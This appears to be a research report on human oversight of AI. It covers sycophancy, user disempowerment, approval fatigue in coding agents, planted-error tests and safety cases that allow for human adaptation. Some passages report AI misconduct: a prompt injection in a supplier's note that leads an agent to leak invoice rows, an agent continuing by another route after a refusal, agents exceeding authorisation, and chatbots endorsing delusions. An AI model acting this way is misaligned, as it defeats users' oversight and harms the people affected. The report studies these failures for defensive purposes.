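Worse judgement combined with higher ratings is a problem for developers who train on ratings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem could worsen with each round of training. If relying on AI makes people worse at spotting bad answers, their feedback will reward more bad answers, and developers will train the next model on that feedback. The position paper presents this loop as a possibility. Experiments support some of the steps, but researchers would have to follow users and models through several rounds of training to confirm the whole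 loop.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm to users' judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless she needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

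An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to cause this, without researchers reading private messages. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's elaborate belief that others were persecuting her. It appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged.

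A low rate can still affect many people. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 conversations carried such a risk, that would be 350,000 a week.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards. But they also found some apparent cases of actual harm. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

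Among conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Like the sycophancy experiments, this suggests that approval is a poor guide to users' long-term interests. It could also mean that some people want to hand over decisions. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone else isn't always harmful.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models that month, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more and raised more personal problems. For privacy reasons, the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they cannot tell whether any one person became more dependent over the year.

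### Four weeks with a chatbot

Trials that follow the same people can show such changes. OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

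The differences between the assigned groups were modest and mixed. People assigned to use voice seemed to fare somewhat better than those using text, but this advantage was smaller among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones.

The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used the chatbot more, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly limiting some people's use.

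All the groups used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it for four weeks was better or worse than not using it. Four weeks is also a short time for someone's friendships or values to change. The trial compared ways of using a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about whether training had given the chatbot an incentive to make people dependent.

### Optimised, accidental or chosen

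A user's viewing history may not show why her viewing changed. Suppose she watches far more provocative videos in June than she did in January. The company may have trained its app to maximise engagement over several months, so shifting her taste raised the app's score. It may have trained the app only on the next click, and her taste changed as a side effect. Or she may have become interested in an election and looked for such videos. More than one of these explanations may apply.

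The right response depends on what caused the shift. If the training objective rewarded it, a different objective would help. If it was a side effect, the company would have to measure and limit such changes directly. If the user chose the videos herself, preventing her from watching them would override her wishes. Some companies openly intend to change their users, as when a language app optimises its lessons for how much people learn.

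The GPT-4o episode is fairly easy to classify because OpenAI described the training signal involved. The company didn't want a flattering model, but its training rewarded flattery. The Claude conversations are harder to classify because someone who asks for a message to send to her partner has made a choice, but Claude's willingness to write 50 of them may be a product of its training.

The evidence that long-horizon training leads recommenders to shift users' preferences comes mostly from simulations. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. Since then, large field experiments have tested the related question of whether ranking algorithms affect political attitudes.

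During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not changed significantly after three months. The algorithm may still have influenced them earlier, since they had already used it for years and any shift in their attitudes may not have reversed when the feed changed.

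A 2023 experiment on X suggests that recommender systems can change their users. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction within seven weeks. Switching others from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. The experiment did not compare a recommender trained for long-term engagement with one trained on the next click, so it does not show whether the longer horizon itself leads a system to change its users more.

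## Human approval as a safeguard on AI agents

AI agents use tools to run commands, edit documents, send messages or spend money, so they can directly cause harm, such as by deleting a user's files. Many developers therefore make their agents ask a person before acting, and a safety case can then include the premise "a person approves every consequential action". Approval prevents harm only if the agent asks the person about the harmful action, the person recognises that it is harmful, and their refusal stops it.

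### The approver's task

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent proposes commands one at a time, and she approves or refuses each. She is both the user, who wants the bug fixed, and the overseer, who should notice if the 140th command would delete the wrong folder. An airline trains and pays its pilots to supervise automation, but every minute the programmer spends checking commands delays her own work.

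An approval prompt may not show the user what she needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only if she knows what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

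*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

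Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests and saw the agent continue by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

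Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Approving fewer actions therefore doesn't necessarily mean supervising worse. A programmer who reviews all the changes at the end may catch more mistakes than one who clicks "approve" on each change as it comes.

The interruption rate is only weak evidence of active monitoring. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. Turns may also last longer when the agent doesn't stop for approval, giving users more time to interrupt each one. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

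Interviews suggest that developers rarely monitor agents in real time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing a plan with the agent, and reviewing the finished code than into monitoring the agent as it worked. Some who tried to correct an agent mid-task found it easier to stop it and start again.

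The participants studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues took shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One participant had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said every line "looked legit". The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to the volume of work, and note that participants mostly gave agents small tasks, which made monitoring less important.

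*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, found that users could describe supervising less but might not recognise it as it happened, so asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention is a poor test.

Reviewing an action afterwards is good enough only if someone can undo it. A programmer can reverse a bad edit before she releases the code, but she cannot recall a customer's data once the agent has sent it to a stranger. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface for developers are irreversible. If agents needed approval only for those, a reviewer would get about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions and could spend longer on each. But Claude made the estimate by judging actions individually, and an action that looks reversible by itself may not be.

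### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later figure was 97%. Such numbers sound alarming, but they don't show how good the reviewers are. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful:

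| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless requests refused | 45 | 50 |
| Harmful requests refused | 5 | 0 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 0% |

An approval rate doesn't measure how well a reviewer catches harmful actions. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's requests are harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. Two reviewers could each approve 95% of requests, even though one blocks every harmful action and the other blocks none. A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped reading the requests or be under pressure to finish.

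To calculate a detection rate, an analyst has to know which requests were harmful. One way to find out is to wait for errors to come to light and check whether the reviewer approved them. This takes time, and it overstates her detection rate if some of the errors she missed are never discovered. The other way is to plant known errors among the real requests, with safeguards so that approving one does no damage.

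### What reviewers caught

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each use one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

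| Study and method of review | Share of requests that were harmful or unauthorised | Share of those that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description of the action | 6 in 12 | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest interface | 6 in 12 | 24.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 in 18 | 40.3% |

Approval was highest in the study where dangerous requests were rarest, as research on searching for rare targets would predict. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so rarity may not be the only reason. Dangerous requests are probably even rarer in real use.

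In Anthropic's test, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, although it could also have occurred because testers who clicked quickly saw more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic used the study to justify a product change. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans have used an automated check by default instead of asking for approval.

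The automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands and missed 116. The testers caught 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the check blocked. Having the testers review every command too would have raised the total caught to 89.6%. Multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the value of adding human review, as it does for dependent checkers in a power plant.

The automated check did slightly worse on real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A careful engineer may well do better than the paid testers, but a safety case would need evidence of this.

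### Better information, at a price

Hossain and colleagues found that the interface matters. Their fullest version quotes the user's original instruction, identifies the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action. In the invoice example, it would tell the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop to 24.2% could be due to chance. Legitimate approvals also fell slightly, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the fullest interface. The median decision time roughly doubled, from 16 to 33 seconds. At that pace, 200 prompts would take a user nearly two hours.

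Setting rules in advance could reduce the number of prompts. Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Prompts fell from an average of 18 to 11, but 60% of the unauthorised actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people approved each action separately. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved most of the unauthorised actions when the agent asked. The study does not establish why they approved more than the other group. Setting the rules may have made them feel better protected, or seeing fewer prompts may have changed how they judged each one.

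### From a detection rate to a safety claim

A safety case has to count harmful actions that never reach the reviewer, as well as those she misses:

share of harm prevented = share that reaches her × share she recognises × share of refusals that hold

Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. Users have approved 40 of them in advance, so only the other 60 produce an approval prompt. A reviewer who detects 13.6% of these, as in Anthropic's test, refuses about 8. If the agent reaches the same result another way in 2 of those cases, the prompts have prevented about 6 of the 100 harmful results.

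The share of an agent's actions that prompt the user for approval can be low. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let it run almost anything.

Measuring how often a reviewer catches errors requires planting many of them. A reviewer who catches all 5 in a test might still miss 45% in the long run. As with the drivers in a controllability test, she would have to catch 29 out of 29 to support a claim that she catches at least 90%. The planted errors should also be rare and spread through the working day, since a reviewer who expects one in every ten requests will probably look harder than usual.

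Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the agent's own. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing a checker's miss rate on the machine's errors with its miss rate on errors from an independent source. If a reviewer misses 20% of the planted errors but 50% of the agent's, the ratio is 2.5, and the planted test greatly overstates how well she catches the agent's errors.

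### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to do their own work while following a fast stream of plans, commands and results. Most of the time nothing is wrong, so they come to rely on quick judgements and find it hard to switch to careful analysis. Like the operators Bainbridge described, they also get out of practice and lose their clear picture of the situation.

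Mitchell and colleagues' remedies are partly for developers and partly for the organisations that use agents:

| Approach | Examples |
|---|---|
| Make people think before approving | Ask for their own answer first, or what evidence would change their mind |
| Save their attention for important decisions | Set firm limits on the agent, and group related actions for review |
| Check how well they are reviewing | Plant errors, and look for reviews that get faster as the work gets harder |
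| Maintain their skills | Have them regularly do the task without AI |
| Limit fatigue | Enforce breaks and rotate reviewers |
| Give them a reason to refuse | Reward careful review, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval |

Several of these are difficult for someone using an agent alone, who cannot hand the review to a person with no stake in the result. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance. People may also learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that her employer times her could leave each prompt open for 30 seconds without reading it.

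They answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The objection still has some force, because the experienced users in Anthropic's data had changed how they worked, though nobody has shown that they caught more errors.

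Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools will solve the problem of unsafe approvals, but point out that no interface can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better information halved unsafe approvals, but people using the fullest interface still approved about one unsafe request in four.

Others argue that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that users' approval alone is too unreliable a signal for training one.

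The evidence doesn't show that overseeing agents causes lasting harm. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test happened within a session, so a night's rest might reverse it. The studies of deskilling don't settle the question either. To show that agents make experienced reviewers worse at reviewing, researchers would have to plant errors in the work that the same people review over months or years, and compare their results with those of similar people who did not use agents.

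### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use, so the requirement covers an agent that screens job applicants but not most agents that write code. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

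These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify their competence for periods when an automated component is unavailable. American reactor operators, by contrast, must work a minimum number of shifts and pass an annual test. Under the Act, an organisation could train its overseers well at the start and have little idea two years later how many errors they still catch.

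### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. He reviewed 41 of them and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring it then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency that chose the algorithm to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

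Under Green's alternative, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

Other researchers accept that oversight often fails but think institutions can improve it. Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an overseer can be effective if she has the power to intervene, enough understanding of the system, control over her own behaviour and the right intentions. In 2023, Laux proposed designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, so that someone also checks them. These ideas help an organisation design the overseer's job, but they don't show that a given overseer will catch a given error.

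Ghanem would give people fewer tasks. Different AI models, conventional software tools and mathematical proofs can independently check much of a system's work. People would decide what the system ought to do, take responsibility for it and be able to stop it. A tired programmer would not have to inspect every command, but someone would still have to notice when to stop the system.

Green wrote about governments making decisions about citizens, who usually have no say in who checks the algorithm. Someone who gives an agent access to her own files has at least chosen the risk. But the agent can also email her colleagues, publish her customers' data or break a service that strangers rely on, and none of these people agreed to depend on how carefully she reads approval prompts.

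## Safety analysis when the human changes

Someone who reads every approval prompt in her first week with an AI agent may be clicking through them by her tenth. A safety case that relies on her has to allow for that change and give somebody a way to notice it. An analyst can do this in six steps:

1. Write each assumption about people as a claim that somebody could measure.
2. Name what could change it, and how fast.
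3. Model the feedback between the people and the machine.
4. Set a threshold for action.
5. Measure the claim while the system is in service.
6. Decide in advance what to do if the measurement crosses the threshold.

In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, software calculates the dose for each of 10,000 prescriptions a month, and a pharmacist checks it before the drug goes to the ward. The software gets 1% of doses wrong, and pharmacists catch 90% of those errors. So 100 doses a month are wrong and 10 of them reach a patient, which is 0.10% of all doses.

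"Pharmacists catch at least 90% of wrong doses during normal work" is a better assumption to write down than "Pharmacists check every dose", because the hospital can test it, and pharmacists could check every dose without catching any wrong ones.

### How far detection can fall

Suppose an upgrade cuts the software's error rate to 0.2%, or 20 wrong doses a month. Pharmacists now see far fewer errors, and they may come to catch only 40% of them. Then 12 wrong doses a month (0.12%) would reach patients, slightly more than before the upgrade. An analyst using a fixed-human model would expect only 2, because the model keeps detection at 90%.

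If *e* is the share of doses the software gets wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that pharmacists catch, the upgrade reduces harm only if

e₁(1 − d₁) < e₀(1 − d₀)

where 0 means before the upgrade and 1 means after. To find the break-even point, set the two sides equal. Here 0.2% × (1 − d₁) = 0.10%, so d₁ is 50%. In general, detection after the upgrade has to stay above

1 − (e₀/e₁)(1 − d₀)

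The size of the upgrade makes a big difference to how far detection can safely fall:

| Error rate after the upgrade | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 87.5% |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.125% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0% |

Small improvements are the easiest to cancel out. If the upgrade cut errors only to 0.8%, a fall in detection from 90% to 85% would leave patients worse off. If it cut errors to 0.1%, the software alone would be as safe as the old software and the pharmacists together.

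The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If the errors that remain after the upgrade are on average twice as harmful as those before it, e₁ counts double and the break-even rate rises from 50% to 75%.

### Why detection might fall

Pharmacists who rarely find an error may check less closely within weeks. Over a few years, they may also get worse at working out doses themselves. Managers who see few errors may give each pharmacist more prescriptions to check.

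The detection rate can also fall on the first day of an upgrade, even if pharmacists check exactly as they did before. Suppose 80 of the old software's 100 monthly errors were obvious, such as a misplaced decimal point, and pharmacists caught all of those but only half of the other 20, for an overall detection rate of 90%. If the upgrade removes exactly the 80 obvious errors, the rate drops to 50%, and 10 wrong doses still reach patients every month because the upgrade removed only errors that pharmacists were already catching. Telling pharmacists to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much.

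To model gradual adaptation instead, suppose the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the old ones, but each month detection moves a fifth of the way from its current level towards 40%:

| Months since the upgrade | Detection | Wrong doses reaching patients per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 66% | 6.9 |
| 7 | 50% | 9.9 |
| 8 | 48% | 10.3 |
| 12 | 43% | 11.3 |
| Long run | 40% | 12.0 |

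The upgrade starts causing more harm per month than the old software during the eighth month. Because it caused less harm at first, its total harm does not overtake the old software's for about two years, which gives the hospital time to act. If a refresher course restored detection to 90% each time, a yearly course would keep the average at about 8 wrong doses a month, and a course every six months would keep it at about 6.

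Going back to the old software could be dangerous. If pharmacists still caught only 40% of wrong doses, 60 of the old software's 100 would reach patients in the first month.

### Turning an assumption into a warning

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes monitoring a system for signs that an assumption behind its design has failed or is weakening. These signs are called assumption-based leading indicators. Companies have spent decades looking for general indicators that work across an industry, such as maintenance backlogs, with little progress. In 2026, Leveson gave the further example of leaks, which chemical companies commonly track but which would not have revealed the growing risk behind the major accidents of recent decades.

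Leveson and Thomas recommend recording four things for each indicator. For the pharmacy, these might be:

| What to record | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|
| The assumption | Pharmacists catch at least 70% of wrong doses |
| How to check it | Plant known errors among real prescriptions and remove any that a pharmacist misses |
| When to check it | Every month, and after any software update or staff cut |
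| What to do if it fails | Have a second pharmacist work out high-risk doses independently |

The threshold is well above the 50% break-even rate because the hospital needs time to respond. In the model, detection takes about five months to fall from 70% to 50%. The margin also allows for sampling error. If pharmacists catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 78%, so the true detection rate is probably still above 50%.

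Detection in the model passes 70% in the third month, while harm is still well below its old level. A hospital that counted only harmed patients would then think the upgrade was a success, so it needs to track detection as well.

In this plan, a software update or staff cut is a signpost, Leveson and Thomas's term for an event that triggers a check. Using the second pharmacist is a hedging action, which prepares for the possibility that the assumption fails. Leveson and Thomas also describe shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true. For example, the pharmacy could hide the software's answer for high-risk drugs until the pharmacist has entered her own.

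### Assumptions that nobody checked

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the method with TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its safety depends on many assumptions about people. One is that pilots will turn off its instructions only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways. Airlines could check some of these assumptions automatically, using recorded flight data.

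In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. At least two of the assumptions behind the system were already false:

| Assumption | Before the collision |
|---|---|
| Two controllers are on duty | Untrue at night for some time |
| The airline trains its pilots to follow TCAS if a controller disagrees | Untrue for a long time |
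| Pilots do follow TCAS in that situation | Unknown, because nobody had checked |

These three assumptions are much easier to pick out after the accident than to choose in advance from a long list. To address this, Leveson and Thomas propose enforcing as many assumptions as possible through design and using signposts so that people do not have to check the rest constantly.

A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. In 1984, a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Leveson recounts that an audit two years earlier had identified most of the practices that led directly to the release, but the company did not make sure anyone corrected them. When the plant switched off the unit that kept the chemical cool, staff also raised the temperature at which the alarm sounded.

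Leveson describes a bias called defensive avoidance, in which people play down a warning that is stressful or conflicts with their other goals. This is a good reason to agree on the response before the warning arrives. Leveson and Thomas add that people independent of the managers under pressure may need to do the monitoring.

Braganza and Hirsch (2025), in *Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators of Organizational Safety Risk to an Airline*, describe an attempt to use the method in practice. (STAMP is the accident model behind STPA.) They chose four assumptions to monitor: that existing safety measures work, that employees are willing and able to report hazards, that executives have enough expertise, and that staff complete safety actions on time. Their dashboard became a standing item at the airline's safety review meetings and influenced its strategic safety objectives. They report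 no effect on accidents or incidents, and the figures they show are fictitious. Some of the measures are also weak. For instance, executives' years of experience and level of education are poor indicators of whether they make good safety decisions.

### Simulating people and organisations

The table of monthly detection rates came from a single rule. A system-dynamics model can include several rules that affect one another. It represents quantities that build up or drain away, such as vigilance or a backlog of work, and the feedback between them.

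In the pharmacy, managers might respond to a fall in reported errors by giving each pharmacist more prescriptions. The pharmacists then have less time for each one and find even fewer errors, which the managers take as further proof that the software is good. If a patient were harmed, everyone would check more carefully for a while. Depending on how strong these effects are, the share of errors that pharmacists catch could stabilise, collapse or swing back and forth.

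*A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues) describes the standard way to build such a model. The modeller identifies a problem, draws the feedback loops that might cause it, turns them into a simulation, and looks for policies that would change the outcome. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* (Marais and Leveson) offers ready-made patterns for common flaws in safety culture, which could give a modeller a starting point.

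Dulac, Leveson and colleagues applied this approach to NASA in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. They modelled the factors behind the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and analysed the risks of the Independent Technical Authority, which NASA created afterwards to improve safety decisions. Leveson and Thomas later noted that the US Government Accountability Office had documented a gradual weakening of the authority's independence. So the drift was real, but this does not show that a simulation could have predicted its timing.

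An agent-based model simulates each person separately, which helps when an average hides important differences. Suppose two pharmacists check every dose independently, and pharmacists catch 70% of errors on average. If they are all equally good, a pair misses 9% of errors. But if half of them catch 95% and the other half catch 45%, and the weaker half all work at night, the pairs miss about 15% overall and about 30% at night. An agent-based model could also represent new pharmacists copying their colleagues' shortcuts. Gelman and colleagues used an agent-based model to simulate pilots.

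### Updating the safety case in service

US aviation rules already require safety monitoring after a system enters service, including a confidential reporting system that does not punish staff for using it. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes in-service risk management as largely an extension of the earlier hazard analysis, which shows where to collect data.

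In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Silva Castilho (2019) proposes comparing flight data and pilots' voluntary reports with the original STPA. When the data or reports do not match the analysis, analysts reconsider their assumptions about human behaviour and add new defences. According to Silva Castilho, most airline indicators are reactive because they only register that a flight has exceeded some limit. The pharmacy could make a similar comparison. If staff reports showed pharmacists approving doses in batches, the analyst would have to add a scenario for it.

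Service data can quickly overturn an assumption if the failures are obvious. Leveson notes that Boeing expected a type of battery failure on the 787 once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Regulators grounded the aircraft. A drop in how many errors people catch is harder to notice, since nobody may ever trace a patient's illness to a missed dosing error. The hospital therefore has to look for such a drop.

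Measuring detection can also lead to changes in a product, as Anthropic's test of approval prompts did, but a test of single sessions cannot show how detection changes over months.

A developer can also release a system in stages and measure how people use it before each expansion. Each stage has to last long enough for people to adapt. If the pharmacy software's supplier added one hospital every month, eight hospitals would be using the upgrade when the first one crossed the break-even point.

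### Why short trials miss adaptation

In the pharmacy model, about 7 wrong doses a month would be reaching patients at the end of a three-month trial, compared with 10 before the upgrade. The supplier could truthfully report a 30% improvement, but that improvement would disappear within another five months.

The staff in a trial would also be new to the upgraded software, so they might watch it more closely, and they would know they were being studied. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial may have more pharmacists or keener ones. Aircraft tests have a similar problem when the pilots have just practised with the equipment.

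A short trial can also give results that are too pessimistic. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people learned from feedback when to accept an AI's recommendations. A trial that ended before they had learned this would have made the AI look less useful than it was.

### A study that could detect it

Gan and Gan propose introducing an automated tool to different teams in random order, which researchers call a stepped-wedge design. With three teams of pharmacists, it might look like this:

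| Team | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old software | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade |
| B | Old software | Old software | Upgrade | Upgrade |
| C | Old software | Old software | Old software | Upgrade |

In months 13 to 18, Team A has used the upgrade for at least half a year, Team B is just starting and Team C still has the old software. If a staff shortage makes everyone less careful in those months, the effect should appear in Team C's results too. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group. In the last six months, all the teams have the upgrade, so the researchers would have to rely more on earlier comparisons. A real study would need many more than three teams.

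Researchers could test each team of pharmacists before a software upgrade and at intervals afterwards, with and without the software. Pharmacists who get worse only when using the software have probably stopped looking closely. If they also get worse at working out doses without it, they may be losing the skill and need practice. Researchers could randomly give some teams extra practice to see whether it prevents the decline.

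Each test needs correct doses as well as planted errors, because a pharmacist who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan calculate that, for one organisation in their model, increasing the number of correct cases from 100 to 400 while keeping 100 faulty cases would cut the standard error of its measured sensitivity (d′) from 0.25 to 0.16. They also recommend testing the automated tool alone on recent cases. This could reveal that it has become less accurate without anyone noticing, for example because the hospital has started using drugs the software handles badly.

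Planting errors in everyday work can change the detection rate it is meant to measure. After the upgrade, pharmacists see only 20 real errors a month. If the hospital plants another 100, they see 120, which is more than before the upgrade and may keep them alert. The measured rate would then overstate detection in any period or ward without planted errors. The hospital could plant only 10 a month, but it would need ten months to collect 100 results. Or it could plant errors permanently and treat them as part of the safety system.

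Gan and Gan describe two findings that would count against their theory. If people practise less but their unaided detection stays the same, the skill may not fade much in that task. If training maintains the skill cheaply, better automation need not leave an organisation with weaker staff.

### When a simpler assumption is better

Models of adaptation have many parameters that nobody has measured well, so a developer can choose values that give the desired answer. In the pharmacy model, if detection settles at 60% instead of 40%, only 8 wrong doses a month get through and the upgrade is safer than the old software. The outcome also depends on parameter values in Jolakoski and colleagues' model of AI and human thinking, where some values remove the stable healthy state and others lead to repeated cycles.

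This is a strong reason not to approve a system on the basis of a simulation in which people adapt well. It matters less if analysts use the model to decide what to measure and when. The break-even rate of 50% doesn't depend on the model of adaptation, only on the two error rates and the original detection rate. Once the hospital has data from several teams, it can also test the model's predictions for a team whose data the modellers have not seen.

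*A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure* (Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, 2026) describes, without numerical probabilities, how an operator's workload, fatigue and awareness differ between normal operation, a cyberattack and a prolonged attack, and traces how these changes could lead to unsafe control actions. A pharmacy could similarly compare the first week, first year and fifth year with an upgrade. The comparison would help it find hazards, but would not show whether detection was above 50%. Thron and colleagues have demonstrated the framework only on an illustrative scenario.

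Analysts can also assume a low, fixed level of human performance and require the system to be safe even then. A regulator can check this more easily than a simulation. Gan and Gan point out that with a required minimum, analysts also don't need to estimate how often an automated checker will fail, which they can seldom learn from an organisation's own history. A fixed bound makes most sense when an error could be catastrophic and there are few data on how people adapt.

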